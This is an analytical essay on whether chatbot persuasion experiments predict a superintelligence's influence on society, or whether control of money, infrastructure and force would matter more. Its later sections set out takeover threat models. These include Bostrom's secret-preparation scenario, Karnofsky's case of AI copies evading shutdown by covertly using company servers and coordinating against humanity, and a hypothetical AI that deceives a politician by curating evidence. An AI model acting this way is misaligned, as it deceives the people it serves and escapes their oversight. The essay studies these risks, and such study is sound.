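# The channel-mismatch objection: would a superintelligence shape society through power rather than conversation?

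## The inference from chatbot influence, and the objection to it

In a growing number of experiments, people report their opinion on a political question before and after discussing it with a chatbot. The chatbots change opinions, and some writers take this as a sign of how a far more capable AI would shape society. The channel-mismatch objection is that such an AI would act mainly through money, institutions and physical force, so experiments on opinion measure the wrong thing. A "channel" here is a way for an agent to change what a society does: persuasion, exchange, threat or force, or direct control of systems such as power grids and payment networks. "Channel mismatch" is a label for an argument that several authors make in parts, under other names or none.

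### The systems in question

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. A chatbot is a language model set up to converse. An AI agent, usually a language model with tools attached, pursues a task over many steps by doing things like running programs, sending messages and placing orders. Unlike a chatbot in an opinion experiment, which can only talk, an agent may have money to spend.

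*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written largely at Google DeepMind, defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts at virtually all tasks. The comparison is with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. It may consist of millions of copies working in parallel rather than a single mind, and physical and mathematical limits would still apply to it. "Virtually all tasks" includes persuading people, but also trading, engineering, drafting contracts and running a company. The definition alone therefore gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to shape society through one channel rather than another.

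### How a persuasion experiment works

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a design typical of the field. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader or a human one, and after a median of 14 minutes they rated the same position again. A control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral, non-political topic.

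An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre", and the average is 50. A coin toss sends half of them to a chatbot that argues for the charge and the other half to a chatbot that talks about cooking. Afterwards the people who heard the argument average 62, and the people who talked about cooking average 52. The conversational influence effect is

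62 − 52 = 10 percentage points (pp).

The estimated effect of persuasion is 10 points, which is the persuaded group's 12-point shift minus the cooking group's 2-point shift. The subtraction is needed because the cooking group's views drifted a little even though nobody argued with them. It is fair because participants were randomly assigned, so the groups differed only by chance at the start.

An effect of 10 pp is an average across the group. Everyone may have moved 10 points, or a fifth of the group may have moved 50 points while the rest stayed put, so the figure does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. The rating also measures only what people say they think. Some experiments add a measure of behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, let participants give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

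### The inference in premises

The step from such experiments to a forecast about superintelligence has this form:

1. Language models shift people's opinions in conversation.
2. More capable models shift them more.
3. A superintelligence would influence society by the same route.
4. So the effects that experiments measure now predict a superintelligence's influence on society.

The claims about current models rest on data. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues judged AI to be about as persuasive as humans. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found AI systems more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The studies differ in design, so the comparison over time is rough, but its direction is consistent with the second premise.

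The same-route premise differs in that no experiment on a present-day chatbot can test it. Writers tend to assume it without stating it. Clark reported the 2026 results in *Import AI 462*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, and concluded that if AI can out-persuade people, those who control AI can change society. This is a short version of the premise, though Clark was writing about people who command AI systems, not about an AI acting for itself. Hackenburg and colleagues offer something closer to a reason for it. They argue that many collective decisions, in elections, legislation and investment, come down to contests of persuasion. They also warn that an AI with misaligned objectives, meaning aims its makers did not intend, could sway the people whose job is to audit it. Neither text sets out all four steps, so the list reconstructs what a reader has to accept to get from a 15-minute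 chat about policy to a forecast about superintelligence.

The inference depends largely on how strongly one reads "by the same route". If it means "by this route among others", hardly anyone would dispute the premise, but today's effects would then inform a forecast about only one part of a superintelligence's influence and leave the size of the rest unknown. To support a forecast of the whole, the premise has to mean "mainly by this route".

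### What the objection denies

The objector grants that language models change minds and that better models change more of them, but denies that a superintelligence would shape society mainly by changing minds in conversation. Suppose an economist tried to measure how much a central bank affects house prices by polling people before and after they read the bank's press releases. Even if the poll were flawless and the readers really changed their views, it would miss most of the bank's influence, which reaches borrowers through the interest rate whether or not they have read a press release.

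The objection denies a premise, so it removes the argument's support without showing that the conclusion is false. Present effects could still track a superintelligence's influence for some other reason, but someone would have to supply that reason. The objection is also compatible with a superintelligence being powerful, and people who raise it usually expect the influence to be much larger than any opinion study suggests.

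The objection usually combines two claims: that opinion experiments are poor evidence about a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence would shape society mainly through resources, institutions and force. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, for instance because they expect people to let AI systems make their decisions for convenience. So even if an AI would find it hard to seize resources, experiments with chatbots could still be poor evidence about how a superintelligence would influence society.

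The channel objection is separate from a more familiar doubt about persuasion research, which is whether effects found among paid volunteers hold in ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this doubt themselves: people outside a survey may never see the message, and few would sit through a long political chat. Even if every measured effect carried over to the whole population at full strength, an objector could still hold that a superintelligence would exert most of its influence by other means. And the inference would fail if the effects vanished outside the laboratory, even if persuasion were the main channel.

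Forecasters would call this a dispute about reference classes, the sets of past or present cases that people use to forecast a new one. People who draw the inference compare a superintelligence to canvassers, advertisers and present-day chatbots, while those who object compare it to states, large companies and conquerors.

Summerfield and colleagues divide AI's impacts on democracy into three kinds, and this division already contains part of the objection. Epistemic impacts affect citizens' ability to make informed choices. Material impacts include attacks that overwhelm election infrastructure, and foundational impacts include shifts in the balance of wealth and power. Persuasion by chatbot is an epistemic impact, so an opinion experiment provides little evidence about the other two kinds. Summerfield and colleagues do allow, however, that epistemic and material impacts can lead to foundational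 change.

### Kinds of power

Social theorists have generally counted persuasion as a kind of power, so the contrast between "power" and "conversation" is only a convenient shorthand. In *Power* (1938), the philosopher Bertrand Russell listed three ways to influence a person: by direct physical power over the body, such as imprisonment or killing; by rewards and punishments, as when an employer gives or withholds work; and by influencing opinion, which he called propaganda in its broadest sense. He included the training of habits, such as military drill, in the third category, even though a drilled soldier acts without first forming an opinion.

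Russell treated power over matter separately and called its growth through science the chief cause of change in the modern world. His remark is relevant to this dispute because an AI that found a much cheaper way to make steel or medicines could change how millions of people live without arguing with any of them about policy.

Russell also compared power to energy. He argued that power takes many forms, including wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence on opinion, and that no one form is the source of the rest. Power keeps passing from one form into another, and he thought that attempts to isolate a single form had caused serious practical errors. His warning applies both to people who forecast a superintelligence's influence from its effects on opinion alone and to objectors who treat money or force as if it worked without opinion.

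Russell is sometimes cited for the view that opinion underlies everything else. Athenarium's *The rule of three*, an online essay on theories of power, quotes him as writing that opinion is omnipotent. His book sets out the case for this view, which is that armies need soldiers who believe in the cause or trust their commander, and that law needs general respect. But he then calls the conclusion "only a half-truth", because military force can itself produce opinion.

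The economist John Kenneth Galbraith divided power differently in *The Anatomy of Power* (1983). As Athenarium recounts, he distinguished condign power, which works by threatening punishment, from compensatory power, which works by promising reward, and conditioned power, which works by shaping belief. Employers use both condign and compensatory power when they dismiss workers for disobedience and pay them for service. Conditioned power is harder to notice. It works openly through advertising and less openly through schooling and culture, and people who submit to it believe they are following their own sense of what is right.

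Galbraith also traced these instruments to three sources, personality, property and organisation, and considered organisation the most important in modern societies. A chatbot in an opinion experiment may have something like a personality, but during the conversation it has no property to spend and no organisation to command. A superintelligence might have both, and property can also buy persuasion, as when a wealthy candidate pays for airtime.

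Kenneth Boulding, an economist who helped to found peace research, offered a third classification in *Three Faces of Power* (1989): threat power, exchange or economic power, and integrative power. Lloyd, in *Boulding's Global-Socialist Theory of Philanthropy*, quotes his images for them as "the stick, the carrot, and the hug". In a threat, according to Irenees, a website on peace studies, you do something I want or I do something you do not want. Gleditsch explains in *Reflections on Kenneth Boulding's Three Faces of Power* that integrative power moves people through identification, respect or a sense of legitimacy. Boulding ranked it above threat and exchange, but held that none of the three is normally sufficient alone. An army, for example, uses threat power, but it fights well only if its members will act as a team.

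Integrative power overlaps with opinion change but is not the same thing. A soldier who trusts an officer may carry out an order that he privately thinks is foolish, and if a researcher asked him to rate the order from 0 to 100 before and after, his rating might not change. A standard opinion experiment therefore detects only some influences, even among those that work through people's minds.

Set against the channels defined earlier, the three schemes line up roughly as follows.

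| Channel | Russell | Galbraith | Boulding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Influence on opinion | Conditioned power | Integrative power, in part |
| Exchange | Rewards as inducements | Compensatory power | Exchange power |
| Threat or force | Punishments as inducements; physical power over the body | Condign power | Threat power |
| Direct control of systems | Power over matter, in part | No separate instrument | Power to produce and destroy, in part |

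The fit is worst in the bottom row because all three men were writing mainly about people who influence other people, not about a machine that runs other machines.

### Medium and mechanism

The word "conversation" can also mislead, because it names a medium, which carries an influence from one party to another, rather than a mechanism, which is how the influence changes what someone does. An example from the political scientist David Baldwin's *Power and Social Exchange* (1978) shows the difference. A customer who wants a shopkeeper to sell him a loaf of bread can draw a gun and say "or else", beg on his knees, or offer a million dollars, though most likely he will offer the listed price. Each approach can use speech, but the mechanisms are a threat, a plea and an offer, and only the plea much resembles what a chatbot does in an opinion experiment.

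Baldwin also observes that the same sentence can influence people through different mechanisms. "Your money or your life" is a threat when a robber says it. A doctor might say much the same to a patient who will die within a year without an expensive operation, but this is closer to a description of the patient's situation and the price of treatment. Influence also doesn't require words. Someone who secretly controls the temperature in another person's room can get her to take off her sweater without her knowing that anyone tried.

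On Baldwin's account, influence in all these cases works on the costs and benefits a person attaches to each course of action. This suggests a way to distinguish opinion change from other kinds of influence. A persuader changes what someone believes or feels about their options, whereas an offer, a threat or a turned-up thermostat changes the options themselves. The distinction is less clear in practice, since a threat works only if the other person believes it, but it is clear enough to show what the experiments leave out. Hackenburg's chatbots could cite facts and make appeals, but they could not pay participants to agree, threaten them, or give orders they had a duty to obey.

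An AI agent working in an economy could exercise power through plain text. It could send a supplier a purchase order, tell a contractor where to dig, or threaten an official by sending them an embarrassing document. These acts all use language, and some are conversations, but we can't predict how well any of them would work from a measured shift of 10 percentage points on a policy question. An agent could also use money to change opinion without one-to-one conversation, by buying a newspaper and changing its editorial line.

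A superintelligence would almost certainly act through words, as governments and firms do, so the objection is wrong if it is taken to mean otherwise. The defensible version is that changing people's opinions in conversation would account for a small part of what the superintelligence accomplished through its words and other actions.

### The competing views

There are four competing positions on that claim. The first is that collective decisions depend so heavily on what people believe that influence in conversation is a fair predictor of influence on society. The second, which is the objection's positive claim, is that control of money, institutions, infrastructure and force would matter more than anything an AI could talk people into. The third is that persuasion takes few resources and no prior wealth or weapons, so a capable agent would use it early, possibly to gain those other forms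 of power. The fourth is that people would choose to hand decisions to AI systems, so the AI would not need to win an argument or seize anything.

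## The case that influence in conversation predicts influence on society

AI systems have beaten expert human persuaders, and researchers have a fairly good idea why. This supports the view that a superintelligence's influence in conversation is a fair guide to its influence on society. Proponents can also reply that if people keep control of the money, the institutions and the weapons, an obedient AI would influence their decisions mainly by advising them, not by acting on its own account as objectors imagine.

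### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults that tested which features of a language model make it persuasive. Each participant talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The models ranged from very small open ones, which anyone can download and modify, to the leading commercial systems of May 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than reading a 200-word message that GPT-4o had written.

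Scale, roughly the amount of computing power used to train a model, had a modest effect. The researchers estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 percentage points of persuasion. The pattern was clear among open models that they had tuned in the same way. Size predicted little among commercial models, which companies refine by their own undisclosed methods. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, while the much larger GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1.

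Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 percentage points (pp) apart in their effect on opinion, a bigger gap than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more candidate replies would shift opinion most, and had the chatbot send that one. This added 2.3 pp to the effect of the open models, but only about 0.6 pp to that of the commercial models. It raised one small model from about 6 to 9 pp, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o.

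The researchers also varied the prompt, the written instructions a model receives before the conversation. Of the eight strategies they tested, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values. Personalising the model, by giving it a participant's initial opinion or training it on their demographics and politics, added only 0.4 pp on average and never more than 1 pp.

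Most of these results fit the explanation that models persuade by supplying a lot of information. The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. However, many of the claims were wrong, and the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product of the extra claims, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts.

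Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the best combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinion by 15.9 percentage points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. The researchers also predicted that AI might overtake even elite human persuaders because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly.

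### AI against expert persuaders

The prediction held up in the 2026 experiments introduced earlier, in which Hackenburg and colleagues tested six commercial models against several groups of people, over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. One group came from a three-week tournament in which 1,154 online workers competed to change strangers' minds and roughly the top tenth advanced. Another consisted of 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

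| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation but were only 1 pp more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. The 4.1 pp in the table is the AI's lead over the coached debaters in their own study. Measured in the same way, its lead before coaching was 6.0 pp, so coaching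 closed at most about a third of the gap.

Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

The most informative result came when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, whereas the AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second. With the limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to zero, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much.

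The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The 14.7 pence difference arose partly because the AI persuaded more people to give and partly because the gifts were larger. A pound is a small stake, and later experiments on petitions and costs bear on how far such results extend.

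Most of the effect on opinion then faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The AI's remaining effect on opinion is still evidence that some participants had changed their minds and weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But a single conversation is a weak way to shape a society over years, so people would have to keep coming back to conversation for it to have that much influence.

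### What throughput suggests about stronger systems

Throughput here means the rate at which a persuader produces text. The finding that throughput explains the AI's lead supports the case in one respect, because any future system will have plenty of it. Human persuaders can't catch up by training, and an AI can beat a champion debater without understanding people better than the debater does.

The finding also suggests a limit on how much more a stronger system could do in a single sitting. Across the groups and AI conditions they tested, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and added 4.2 pp:

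4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6 pp per doubling.

Another doubling would take the AI to 74 claims. At its current number of words per claim, that is nearly 4,000 words in a 14-minute conversation, or about 270 words a minute. Adults read at roughly that pace, so they would have no time left to reply. This calculation is rough because it relies on two conditions that differed in speed as well as in number of claims, but it suggests that people's reading speed would become the limit quite soon, however fast the AI could write.

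A stronger system could get around this by choosing better claims rather than making more of them, or by talking with the same person every day for a year. The experiments don't settle how much either would add, but they give some indication of recent progress. The best model in the 2025 experiments moved opinion by nearly 12 percentage points, and the AI systems in the 2026 experiments moved it by about 13 or 14 points. The comparison is loose because the issues and instructions differed. Still, AI models improved a great deal in other ways over that period, with no sign of a comparable jump in persuasion.

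Decent evidence suggests that more capable models shift opinion more, but the effect grows slowly with capability. Forecasting a superintelligence's influence from these numbers requires a reason to expect the effect to grow faster, or at least to keep growing at the same rate well past the measured range.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Some people think persuasive ability can't rise far above that of the best humans. The blogger nostalgebraist has doubted that anyone could be better at creating cults than the most successful cult leaders in history. He could imagine an AI matching L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but not a "super-Hubbard" who could win over people with no inclination to join a cult.

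Scott Alexander, another blogger, replied that the most extreme case anyone has seen is rarely the most extreme case possible. Socrates might have thought nothing could get colder than an Athenian winter, but physicists needed careful experiment and theory to find the real lower limit. Alexander also denied that Hubbard is the most extreme human case. When Hitler joined the party that became the Nazis, it had 55 members, and he ruled Germany little more than a decade later. Muhammad began by converting his family and friends and ruled Arabia by the time he died. Alexander argued that Hubbard looks like the limit only because people stop calling a leader a cult leader once he succeeds on a larger scale.

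The point about the burden of proof is good, but the historical examples are weaker. First, many people have wanted to lead nations or found religions, and the famous ones are those whose ambition met the right circumstances. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, answers that luck can't fully explain their success, because Hitler and Lenin wrote down their plans years before carrying them out. It adds that a patient AI could wait for its opportunity, as Lenin did. That answer seems right but limited. Second, the examples mix conversation and power, the two channels this dispute tries to separate. Hitler had a paramilitary organisation before he had a government, and Muhammad returned to Mecca with an army. An objector could cite both men as evidence that words have the most influence when backed by force.

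Another argument is that an AI could combine the skills of many human persuaders. Different persuaders succeed with different people, as when a warm salesman wins over one person and a stern preacher another. An AI that could do what each of them does, and could tell which approach suited the listener, would outdo all of them without inventing anything new. It could also rehearse a conversation many times against a simulation of the listener, and would never lose its temper or get tired.

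This is a plausible way to surpass the human record, but the experiments give it little support so far. It depends on matching the approach to the person, and in the 2025 experiments personalisation added less than half a point. In 2026 the persuaders within each human group differed very little, so there was little exceptional talent to combine. However, a short text chat between strangers may be a poor place to find such talent, since a great preacher's would probably not show in six typed messages about transport policy.

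Doubters also argue from evolution. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, pointed out that our ancestors had much to gain from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so there shouldn't be many easy tricks left to find. She also mentioned MKUltra, a Cold War research programme on mind control that had little success. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argued similarly that evolution never selected people for proving theorems, so machines should surpass us in mathematics long before they do in persuasion.

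A related doubt is whether extra intelligence helps much with persuasion. It is useless in noughts and crosses, which a competent child can play perfectly, but in chess it keeps helping up to a very high level of play. Persuasion may be closer to noughts and crosses than people assume, because so much depends on the listener's mood, loyalties and circumstances, which no argument controls.

In short text conversations about policy, the 2026 results show that the best human performance isn't the upper limit of persuasion, since none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average. The results don't show whether the limit is a few points higher or much higher. Apparent limits have also moved when the format changed. Bocconi University, describing research on single written messages, reported that small models could already match humans and that persuasiveness showed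 signs of levelling off as models grew, but noted that conversation might change that limit. The 2025 experiments then found that conversation was considerably more persuasive than a single message.

The dispute would be easier to resolve if people agreed on what counts as superhuman persuasion. Barnes proposed a more modest test than the ability to convince anybody of anything. An AI passes if a person who knows it may be lying, after talking with it for as long as they like, has an even chance of trusting it above their other sources for the next few days. She argued that the effect need not be permanent if the person comes back before it wears off. That would make the steep decay in the 2026 follow-up much less of an obstacle. In 2021 she put the chance of such an AI at 15%, on the condition that it arrived well before AI capable of long-range strategy.

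In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote on X that many people, possibly including himself, would get "one-shotted" (a gaming term for being defeated by a single blow) by super-persuasive superintelligences. He offered no evidence, as IBTimes UK noted in *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026). His remark shows what one prominent AI developer expects, but it doesn't help establish how persuasive a superintelligence could be.

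### If the superintelligence is obedient

An objector who expects even a very persuasive superintelligence to rely on money and force usually assumes that it has its own aims and the means to pursue them. But its makers might succeed in building one that does what people ask, and laws and constitutions might leave decisions with the voters, ministers, judges and company boards who make them now.

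A superintelligence that owned nothing and commanded nobody could still shape society through its advice. Suppose a health minister asks it how to spend next year's budget. It recommends closing a dozen small hospitals and building three large ones, explains why, and answers her questions for an hour, and she signs the order. Builders, bankers and police officers may play a part in what follows, but they act on her authority. The AI influenced the outcome only through what it told her. If people with formal power throughout a society consult the same kind of system, advice becomes the main channel through which AI influences what that society decides.

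The objector can reply that an obedient superintelligence would also do work, which might change the world more than its advice. If the minister told it to design a vaccine, millions of people could live longer without anyone having changed their mind. This is a fair point about the amount of change, but the AI's advice would still influence the direction, because someone has to choose a vaccine over a weapon or a bridge, and they would probably ask the AI first.

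In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, the philosopher William MacAskill asks what character AI advisers should have. He thinks they should nudge people towards acting on their better nature, and should not flatter them or serve only their narrow self-interest, at least where the stakes are highest, as in political advice. Such an adviser would influence its users in conversation, with good intentions and presumably with their approval, but its designers would choose which way to nudge them. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for.

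Advice differs from the persuasion in the experiments, however. Rushing (2026), in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that it is a mistake to picture an AI persuader as a salesman. He imagines a politician who once ignored an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, after which her state paid $40 million for emergency repairs. Later the AI tells her that a trusted adviser is working against her. Her chief of staff has noticed the man's absences, and a think-tank report criticizes his record, but the AI has shaped those impressions too. When she asks for opposing evidence, it shows her the weakest available. She believes the AI, mostly because believing it has served her well before.

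Rushing's AI is deliberately deceiving her, so it is not the obedient system under discussion. But she would trust an honest AI just as much, and it would have just as much control over which evidence she sees. This influence seems to come from deference to a competent adviser and to have little to do with skill at persuasion, which weakens the case that conversation experiments are a good guide. The experiments measure how far a stranger's arguments move someone in fifteen minutes, not what happens after an adviser has been right for two years. If advice is the main channel, they are right to study conversation but largely miss the mechanism by which it influences people, and they could easily understate the effect.

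Politicians have always depended on advisers, some of them dishonest, and democracies have survived. But a human adviser can reach only a few decision-makers, who also hear from rival advisers and do much of the thinking themselves. One AI model could advise thousands of offices at once and also summarise the memos they receive from rival advisers.

### An adviser that is persuasive and wrong

Making AI obedient and honest would not remove the danger that worries Wei Dai, a computer engineer whom the research organisation Forethought describes as known for his work in cryptography and AI safety. Commenting on MacAskill's proposals, he argued that AI-optimised persuasion would probably replace human debate, even if no one person or group gained overwhelming power. He thinks this would break whatever poorly understood mechanism has produced past moral and philosophical progress.

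In a dispute today, each side makes its case with limited skill, people test the arguments on one another over years, and a bad argument sometimes loses because someone exposes it. The worry is that if both sides give the job to AI systems that search for whatever will convince the audience, success will depend more on how well the systems search and less on whether the claim is true. The experiments offer some support for this. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so AI could leave people better informed if it were more accurate than what it replaced.

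A well-meaning system could also mislead people. Suppose a friendly superintelligence works out a theory of ethics that contains a subtle mistake. It sincerely believes the theory, explains it better than any philosopher has, and answers every objection. People adopt the theory and change their laws to match. The AI would have changed society through conversation alone, without any deception or seizure of power for people to detect or resist, and its skill at persuasion would make the mistake harder to correct.

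Ordinary training methods could make this more likely. Developers who want a model to be good at philosophy might have philosophers grade its arguments, but this rewards whatever philosophers find convincing. Barnes raised the same problem with customer feedback, which tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their existing mistakes. She suspected that the larger risk from persuasive technology comes when developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense but people still lack the philosophical competence to handle the result. But she estimated that the risk from persuasion, as a problem separate from alignment, was about a tenth as large as the risk from the more standard scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong aims.

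How much weight to give the case of the mistaken adviser depends partly on whether AI can answer moral questions correctly. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives a probability of about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, but accepts that philosophical answers generally can't be verified. One proposed safeguard is to penalise a model in training whenever it persuades people of a provably false claim. This could work for mathematics or documented facts, but there is usually no proof to check answers against on the questions where a mistaken adviser would do the most harm, such as what people owe to future generations.

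## The case that control of resources and institutions would matter more

An adviser changes society only when somebody acts on its advice. People who raise the channel-mismatch objection expect a superintelligence to depend much less on listeners, because talking would be only one of the things it did well. In a well-known version of this view, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, and the others are economic productivity, hacking, technology research, strategising and intelligence amplification (an AI's ability to improve its own intelligence). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom counted an AI as having a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation at the task.

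### What the other superpowers could change

An AI could use economic productivity, hacking or technology research to change society without changing anyone's opinions. Economic productivity brings in money, which buys labour, land and computing power. If an AI-run manufacturer sold batteries at half the usual price, its competitors would close and the towns around their factories would lose their main employer. Hacking gives control of machines that people rely on. Whoever controls a payment network can stop a city's shops from trading. Technology research, in Bostrom's list, can produce military force, surveillance and space transport. A country that could reliably shoot down nuclear missiles could make demands that its rivals would once have ignored.

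Strategising and intelligence amplification work less directly. A good strategist might buy a small port years before a rival needs it. An AI that is good at AI research could build abilities it lacks, including social skills, and so overcome an early weakness at persuasion.

Bostrom didn't weight his list, so persuasion being one of the six entries doesn't mean it would contribute a sixth of the result. He gave social manipulation several uses, such as escaping human control and winning support. In his takeover scenario, the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret, and acts openly only once it is strong enough not to need secrecy. Persuasion helps mainly during the preparation, and by the last stage the AI relies on what it has built or taken.

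Bales's definition of power helps explain why this literature concentrates on resources. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money or control of energy or computing technology. An AI that wants to prove theorems and an AI that wants to sell shoes could both use more of these, so either might try to get them. Shifting voters' support for a road charge by 10 points, by contrast, helps only someone who cares about the road charge.

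Bales accepts that shaping people's beliefs is also a form of power. He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably, and he argues that humanity would lose its influence over civilisation only if AI became extremely powerful, which he considers speculative.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Bostrom was writing about an AI far more intelligent than any person, but Holden Karnofsky argued that human-level AI would be enough to defeat humanity. He made the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, and he expressly excluded subtle manipulation. He asked what would happen if AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities coordinated with one another and tried to do this, leaving aside why they would want to.

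His argument depends on the gap between the cost of developing an AI and the cost of running it. Researchers count computing work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He drew both figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, choosing values that fit a fairly early arrival, around 2036. Dividing one by the other gives

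10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years.

The computation used to train the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. If training took a year, the owner could run them all at once on the same machines. If training took less time, the machines must have been more powerful, so they could run even more copies at once.

Karnofsky wrote that this population would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, software engineer or trader. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on it, so the population might soon pass a billion.

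Karnofsky expected the AIs to avoid being shut down by finding servers that nobody would switch off, for example by appearing to do a company's work while using its servers for their own purposes. A fairly small protected site could then run a very large number of AIs that earned money, developed weapons and broke into computer systems elsewhere. He compared the AIs to people planning a revolution, who mostly behave themselves until they see a chance to win together.

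Another reply is that many companies and governments would have their own AI systems, so none could dominate. Karnofsky answered that if AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to work together, the relevant comparison is between the total strength of AIs and the total strength of humans. But systems that rival companies trained for different purposes might have no more reason to side with one another than with their owners, and then that comparison would be misleading.

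### How newer figures change the estimate

Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies is a 2022 estimate for a system that did not yet exist. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, the largest known training run as of September 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Karnofsky assumed 2,000 times as much. If each copy still needed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the same calculation would give only about 160,000 copies running for a year.

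However, training runs have grown about fivefold a year, and at that pace they would go from the size of Grok 4's to 10³⁰ FLOP in less than five years. *Counting AGIs*, an essay that compares several such estimates, projected that growth would slow from 2030, when electricity supply would become the main limit, and that a run would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in about 2034. Both projections are earlier than Karnofsky's 2036.

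The size of one training run is a rough guide to the number of copies, because AI companies use a lot of hardware for other things, including serving customers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) therefore starts from how much text OpenAI's models produce. The paper's estimate for GPT-5 was about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people. But on software tasks of known length, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a working day, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

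Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated about 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks that AI could already do in 2025, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

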